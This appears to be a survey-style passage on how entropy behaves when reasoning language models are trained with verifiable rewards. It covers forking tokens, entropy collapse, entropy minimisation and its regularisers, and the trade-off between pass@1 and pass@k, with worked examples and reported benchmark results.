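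Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, use entropy to choose candidate forks and resampling to check them. They take the five positions with the highest entropy in a response, try three alternatives at each, and generate ten continuations from each alternative. A position counts as a fork if more than half the continuations from any one alternative end in a different answer from the original response. This needs only 150 continuations per response and excludes false forks, such as a choice between "company" and "company's".

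They applied it to models that judge whether two numbers in financial reports refer to the same fact. In a model trained first on human explanations and then with RLVR, the forks were often words specific to the task, such as "different" and "annual". In a model trained with RLVR alone, the forks were more often "but", "if" and "because". So some connectors on the high-entropy word lists also count as forks under a test based on outcomes.

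However, the test has no control, because it never resamples the continuation after the original token. Suppose a problem is so hard that 60% of continuations disagree with the original answer whatever the next token is. All five positions would then count as forks, including one where the only choice is between "Thus" and "So".

Low entropy should rule out forks more reliably than high entropy identifies them. Knowing the next token reduces answer entropy, on average, by at most the token's entropy. A token with an entropy of 0.01 nats therefore removes almost no uncertainty on average, while a high-entropy token may remove a lot or none. In the example, the choice between "Thus" and "So" doesn't reduce uncertainty about the method or the answer. The choice between "factor" and "substitute" reduces uncertainty about the method by the full 0.69 nats, but reduces answer entropy only from 0.50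 to 0.42 nats.

This limit applies to averages, so a rare token can still change the outcome when the model samples it. If a model has a 1% chance of copying a digit wrongly, the token entropy is only about 0.06 nats, but the error may make the solution wrong. A search that starts from the highest-entropy tokens will miss this error.

Resampling whole sentences is another way to reduce the computation, because a trace has far fewer sentences than tokens. *Thought Anchors* (2025) generates 100 continuations that keep a given sentence and 100 that start just before it. From the second set, it keeps only the continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original, so a change from "Thus" to "So" does not count. It then compares the two sets' distributions of answers. Sentences that make a plan or express doubt, including those that backtrack, affected the answer more than sentences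 that recall facts or calculate. This result supports Wang, Xu and colleagues' emphasis on planning, and it does not depend on a list of common phrases.

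## When does preserving entropy in training help a model find solutions?

Preserving entropy helps if the model keeps using different methods that solve different problems, and if something can check the results. Otherwise, the extra entropy may be mistakes or different wordings. RLVR, which rewards a model for right answers, usually lowers entropy quickly. The model makes fewer mistakes, but it may also stop using some methods that work.

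### One round of training

Take the equation from the previous section, x⁴ − 5x² + 4 = 0, and suppose a model factors it in 50% of its attempts and substitutes u = x² in 10%. This time, assume that both methods always lead to the right answer and that the other 40% of attempts contain a mistake. A round of RLVR with GRPO then has three steps:

1. The model writes eight solutions. Say four of them factor, one substitutes and three are wrong.
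2. Software compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The average reward is 0.625, so each right solution has an advantage of 0.77 and each wrong one −1.29.
3. Training makes the five right solutions more likely and the three wrong ones less likely.

Both methods earn the same reward per solution, but training reinforces factoring four times as often as substitution. In 43% of such rounds, none of the eight attempts would use substitution.

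We can follow this over many rounds in a simplified model that treats each method as a single choice. The basic policy-gradient rule changes a choice's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage. When mistakes have fallen to 1% of attempts, factoring has risen to about 96% and substitution has dropped from 10% to about 3%. Entropy over the three choices has fallen from 0.94 to 0.19.

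The lost method may be useful on another problem. For example, substitution solves x⁴ − 5x² + 5 = 0, which can't be factored with whole numbers. If the model uses each method at the same rate as before on this equation, the chance that at least one of eight attempts uses substitution falls from 57% to 22%.

### When one attempt gets better and many attempts get worse

If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

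pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Averaged over a set of problems, pass@k estimates the share that a model can solve within k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used it to test whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches models anything new, and found that base models already produced correct outputs when given 128 or 1,024 attempts. According to the paper, even random tokens would eventually form a solution if k were astronomically large.

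Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained two Qwen2.5 models with six RLVR methods. These are three of their results on MATH-500, before and after training. The first column of figures uses the most probable token at each step, so it is close to pass@1 but not identical:

| Model and method | Accuracy with one attempt | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, DAPO | 36.0% → 77.2% | 94.8% → 92.6% |
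| Qwen2.5-3B, GTPO (a variant of GRPO) | 48.6% → 61.0% | 92.8% → 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, KL-Cov (described below) | 48.6% → 62.6% | 92.8% → 93.6% |

DAPO more than doubled accuracy with one attempt per problem, but with 64 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 11 fewer of the 500 problems than it had before training. Because this loss is small and comes from a single training run, it is less convincing than GTPO's loss of 36 problems.

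The KL-Cov result shows that pass@k need not fall. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B trained with reinforcement learning kept a wide lead over the originals up to k = 16, though the lead of a 1.5-billion-parameter model shrank. Sixteen attempts may be too few for a base model to catch up. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. The teacher can supply methods that the model would rarely sample on its own.

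### Why entropy collapses

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and code. Average token entropy fell steeply and then approached zero when no measures were taken to preserve it. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

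They fitted the relationship between accuracy R and token entropy H with the formula

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.7. Accuracy is then 16% at an entropy of 1 nat, 37% at 0.5 and 48% at 0.1. Once entropy reaches zero, accuracy is b − a, or 50%, and more training of the same kind brings no further gain. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

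Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve can connect them even if neither causes the other. The formula therefore does not show that a model must lose entropy to become more accurate. Cui and colleagues say the pattern may not be universal, since other researchers have seen different patterns with other models or with training data that the model did not generate.

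Their explanation of the collapse is more general. When training changes the logits at some position, the change in entropy there is approximately

change in H ≈ −Cov(log p, change in logit),

where the covariance weights each possible token by its probability p. Entropy falls when training raises the logits of likely tokens or lowers those of unlikely ones, and it rises in the opposite cases. If a model's likely choices tend to be right, rewarding right answers mostly reinforces what is already likely. Yu and colleagues checked the formula over 44 intervals between saved versions of their models, and it correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42.

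A tiny share of tokens has most of the effect. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average contribution to the covariance was 0.003 over all tokens and 5.654 over the top 0.02%. Cui and colleagues therefore tried two remedies that act only on such tokens. Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of them out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to the model's probabilities at the most extreme ones. These are the reported averages over seven maths benchmarks:

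| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

When entropy levelled off under GRPO, it was still more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. But other ways of preserving entropy did not help. An entropy bonus in the training objective had little effect when it was small, made entropy explode when it was large, and kept entropy stable without improving accuracy at an intermediate value. Penalising distance from the original model also stabilised entropy, but made accuracy worse. Cui and colleagues report no relationship between the level of entropy they maintained and the model's performance, so the gains from KL-Cov may depend on which updates it restrains rather than on how much entropy remains.

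Entropy collapse also affects how well entropy works as a warning sign. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were more poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less closely.

### Lowering entropy on purpose

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, found that training a model to lower its entropy can improve it, which suggests that losing entropy is not harmful in itself. They used three methods to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 maths problems without the answers. The first trains the model directly to lower token entropy in its own solutions. The other two use reinforcement learning, with a reward for either low token entropy or solutions to which the model assigns high probability.

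| Training | Uses right answers? | Average of five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1% |
| RLOO, a similar method | Yes | 43.9% |
| Lowering token entropy directly | No | 40.2% |
| Reward for low token entropy | No | 42.9% |
| Reward for probable solutions | No | 41.6% |

Training of this kind makes a model more likely to do what it already tends to do. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and gives one of two answers to each. It is right 60% of the time on 70 of the questions and 40% of the time on the other 30. If training makes it always give its most likely answer, its accuracy rises from 54% to 70%. But it now fails the other 30 questions on every attempt, so pass@8 falls from about 99% to 70%. If the model's most likely answer were right on only 30 of the 100 questions, the same training would lower accuracy from 46% to 30%.

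Sharpening therefore improves accuracy when a model's most probable answers are usually right, which is also when self-consistency helps. Agarwal and colleagues found cases where this condition seems to fail. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed at about 66% under their methods on a task of predicting how a particular person would judge new situations. On MATH-500, their methods raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 40.6% to between 41.0% and 42.2%, while RLOO raised it to 52.0%. Llama also got worse on another maths benchmark. They suggest that Llama lacks some of the reasoning behaviours that Qwen already has. Llama had also been instruction-tuned, whereas the Qwen model in the table had not, so some of Qwen's gain may come from learning to answer in a consistent format.

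Other results also suggest that entropy minimisation brings out existing abilities. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from one unlabelled example and about ten steps, which is too little training to teach a model mathematics. The gains also appeared in a model trained from scratch on text that excluded the test material. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* minimises semantic entropy, which favours common meanings rather than common wordings. This raised the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B model's accuracy from 33.7% to 51.6% without labelled answers.

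Raising entropy can also work. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* reports that training with an entropy bonus and no reward for right answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 27.4% on MATH-500. Agarwal and colleagues note that such training eventually breaks the model. Still, if both raising and lowering entropy can improve closely related models, a gain in accuracy alone is weak evidence about the role entropy played.

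Cui and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues. Cui and colleagues also saw most of the improvement while entropy was falling quickly, and worried about what happens afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to stop their reinforcement learning runs early, and measured accuracy rather than pass@k, so their experiments would not show whether the model had lost rarer methods.

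### Why a general bonus for entropy adds noise

An entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over more tokens, whether or not they make sense in context. Suppose a model gives "so" a probability of 0.95. If the remaining 0.05 all goes to "wait", the entropy is 0.20 nats. If it is spread evenly over 10,000 tokens that make no sense in context, the entropy is 0.66 nats, so the bonus is more than three times as large.

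In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the term "reasoning sparks" for words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" when a model samples them at low probability and they may start a new line of thought. During GRPO training, these words came to appear mainly where the model was already nearly certain to write them. Adding an entropy bonus did not restore their earlier role, and it also made out-of-place words such as "cost" and "fine" more common. Average accuracy over five maths benchmarks was 48.6% with GRPO alone and 23.3% with the bonus for Qwen2.5-32B, and 57.4% and 50.4% for Qwen3-14B. Huang, Xu and colleagues tried only one size of bonus, and Cui and colleagues had found that the size matters a great deal.

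Their alternative, Lp-Reg, tries to protect the sparks without the noise. It first removes every token whose probability is less than 2% of the most likely token's. If "so" has 0.90, "wait" 0.05, "but" 0.03 and thousands of others share 0.02, the threshold is 0.018 and only the three words remain. Rescaling gives them 0.918, 0.051 and 0.031. Training then penalises the model for moving too far from these probabilities, but only at sampled tokens that meet three conditions:

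- The token is among the 0.5% or 1% least probable in the training batch.
- It survived the filter.
- It occurs in a wrong solution, where ordinary training would make it rarer still.

With Lp-Reg, Qwen3-14B reached 60.2%, compared with 57.5% for the next best method, which trained only on forking tokens. Qwen2.5-32B's lead was about one percentage point. These are the best scores reached during each run, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter, entropy rose sharply and accuracy collapsed. When they protected the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy instead of the least probable ones, accuracy did not improve.

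Huang and colleagues found that the highest-entropy tokens were mostly formatting or terms such as "sqrt" and "times", whereas Wang, Yu and colleagues had found words such as "suppose" and "however". This may be because Huang and colleagues studied a base model at the start of training, while Wang, Yu and colleagues studied a finished reasoning model.

Low probability is also only a rough sign of noise. On average, the exploratory words had higher probabilities than the irrelevant ones, but a correct but unusual method could start with a token below the threshold. Huang and colleagues reported accuracy rather than pass@k, and they did not resample from the protected tokens to see whether they led to different reasoning.

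Researchers also disagree about what to do with uncertain tokens in wrong solutions. *HTPO* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) penalises high-entropy tokens in wrong solutions more heavily, because the reasoning may have gone wrong there. It also gives high-entropy tokens more influence in right solutions to hard problems. It beat DAPO by 8.6 percentage points on AIME 2024, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. Lp-Reg softens penalties in wrong solutions, though it selects tokens by probability rather than entropy. Both methods beat their baselines, so their accuracy gains don't show which uncertain tokens training should protect.

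### The same entropy with different contents

Yu and colleagues argue that the total amount of entropy is the wrong thing to monitor. Consider three models that solve the first equation above:

| What the model does | Entropy | Source of the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, factoring half the time and substituting half the time | 0.69 | Two correct methods |
| Always right by factoring, with two equally common wordings | 0.69 | Wording |
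| Always factors, but makes the same mistake half the time | 0.69 | Right and wrong attempts |

Only the first model has variety that could help on another problem. To separate the cases, Yu and colleagues split the entropy over whole solutions:

H(solution) = H(right or wrong) + p H(solution | right) + (1 − p) H(solution | wrong),

where p is the chance of a right answer. In the training example, entropy fell from 0.94 to 0.19. By this formula, about four-fifths of the fall came from removing uncertainty about whether the answer would be right, and the rest from concentrating on factoring.

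The framework then excludes solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and groups the rest by method. If H is the entropy over methods, e^H is the effective number of methods. Retention is the effective number after training divided by the effective number before. In the example, the effective number falls from 1.57 to 1.15, so retention is 73%.

Yu and colleagues trained each model on the same 8,000 problems, with eight attempts per problem. They measured entropy and retention on 200 separate prompts, using an AI judge whose groupings were audited by people. Total entropy did not predict which method would do best, and high entropy was neither necessary nor sufficient for good accuracy. GTPO drove token entropy close to zero within a quarter of the training, but the 7-billion-parameter model reached 71.0% on MATH-500, almost the same as GRPO's 71.8%. For the smaller model,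 Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and the highest accuracy, 65.4%, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and reached 62.6%.

Token entropy was higher in wrong solutions than in right ones for all 12 trained models. This also held when Yu and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same questions, though for two models the difference could have been due to chance. Comparing attempts at the same question avoids mixing easy and hard questions, but the comparison covers only 40 to 57 questions per model. These results suggest that preserving token entropy preserves uncertainty particularly in failed attempts.

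Retention was between 84% and almost 100%, so every training method narrowed the range of correct solution methods at least slightly. Training methods with higher retention tended to have higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across six training methods for the smaller model and 1.00 across five for the larger. Yu and colleagues call this result exploratory because they compared so few training methods and ran each only once. Retention did not predict accuracy with one attempt. On the larger model, DAPO had the highest single-attempt accuracy despite keeping fewer solution methods than GRPO. Yu and colleagues did not measure entropy from wording, so the experiment does not show how much of the lost entropy was redundant.

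### Fewer branches but better recovery

*BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether RLVR removes only variation in style. It mainly compares distilled models, which learn from another model's solutions, with the same models after further training with RLVR.

The mathematics experiment used about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME questions, collected from four reasoning models. An AI judge merged steps with the same meaning, turning the solutions to each question into a tree whose branches are different ways to continue. At 200 branching points, two pairs of models wrote 128 continuations each. After RLVR, entropy over the meanings of these continuations was 0.17 nats lower for Qwen3-8B and 0.43 nats lower for Gemma-3-12B. The number of different continuations fell by about two for Qwen3-8B and about eight for Gemma-3-12B.

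They also measured how evenly models divided their preference between two given continuations. After RLVR, models favored one continuation more strongly, even when the two differed in meaning. In three of four model families, the change was larger for such pairs than for two wordings of the same step. The changes were consistent but small, with entropy over the two options falling by 0.006 to 0.035 nats on average, out of a possible 0.69.

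Mazes make exploration easier to measure, because every move is left, right, up or down. Saha and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 500 mazes and then changed which moves the software allowed:

| Success rate | Distilled | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 7.6% | 13.0% |
| Software blocks moves into walls | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| Software steers the model off the shortest path | 3.8% | 4.6% |

RLVR made the model better at avoiding walls, which helped when it had to follow the rules by itself. When the software enforced the rules, the distilled model did much better. Saha and colleagues conclude that the distilled model had kept a wider range of valid routes. Its training examples may also have taught it good routes that it usually failed to complete because it hit a wall, so the result may reflect knowledge of the maze as well as the variety of its routes.

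The models became better at recovering from errors even though their outputs became less varied. In maze positions where the only way to the goal was to turn back, RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's average probability of turning back from 0.7% to 15.4%. In mathematics, the researchers inserted an irrelevant step from another problem into a partial solution. The share of cases in which the model still answered correctly rose from 7.7% to 13.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 9.0% to 13.2% for Gemma-3-12B. Gemma's accuracy without the inserted step rose only from 23.6% to 26.4%, so higher general accuracy explains only part of its improvement.

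A model can consider fewer alternatives at each point and still be more likely to abandon a bad one. Saha and colleagues suggest that RLVR improves single attempts by making them more valid, but also reduces their variety, which limits how much repeated attempts help.

### Methods, a checker and enough attempts

Whether variety helps depends on what happens after the model writes its attempts. Suppose one method solves 60 of 100 problems and another solves 40, including 20 that the first can't. A model that always uses the first method solves 60 problems however many times it tries. A model that picks one of the two methods at random for each attempt solves 50 on average with one attempt, 65 with two and almost 80 with eight.

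These figures assume that something, such as a set of tests for a program, can recognise a right answer. Without a checker, the user has to choose among the attempts. If each method gives the same wrong answer whenever it fails, a vote over many attempts is right about half the time on the 60 problems that only one method solves. The varied model then solves about 50 problems, ten fewer than the model that uses one method. If the model varies only its wording of the first method, it solves at most 60 problems, however many attempts it makes.

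Alternative correct methods are especially useful during RLVR training, because the model makes several attempts at each problem and a checker grades them. If each attempt at a hard problem has a 1% chance of success, a group of eight contains a correct solution only about 8% of the time. Otherwise all eight rewards are zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Keeping a rare method that works on such problems gives training more successes to reinforce. But a user who asks a question once and can't check the answer may be better off with a model that has settled on its most reliable method.
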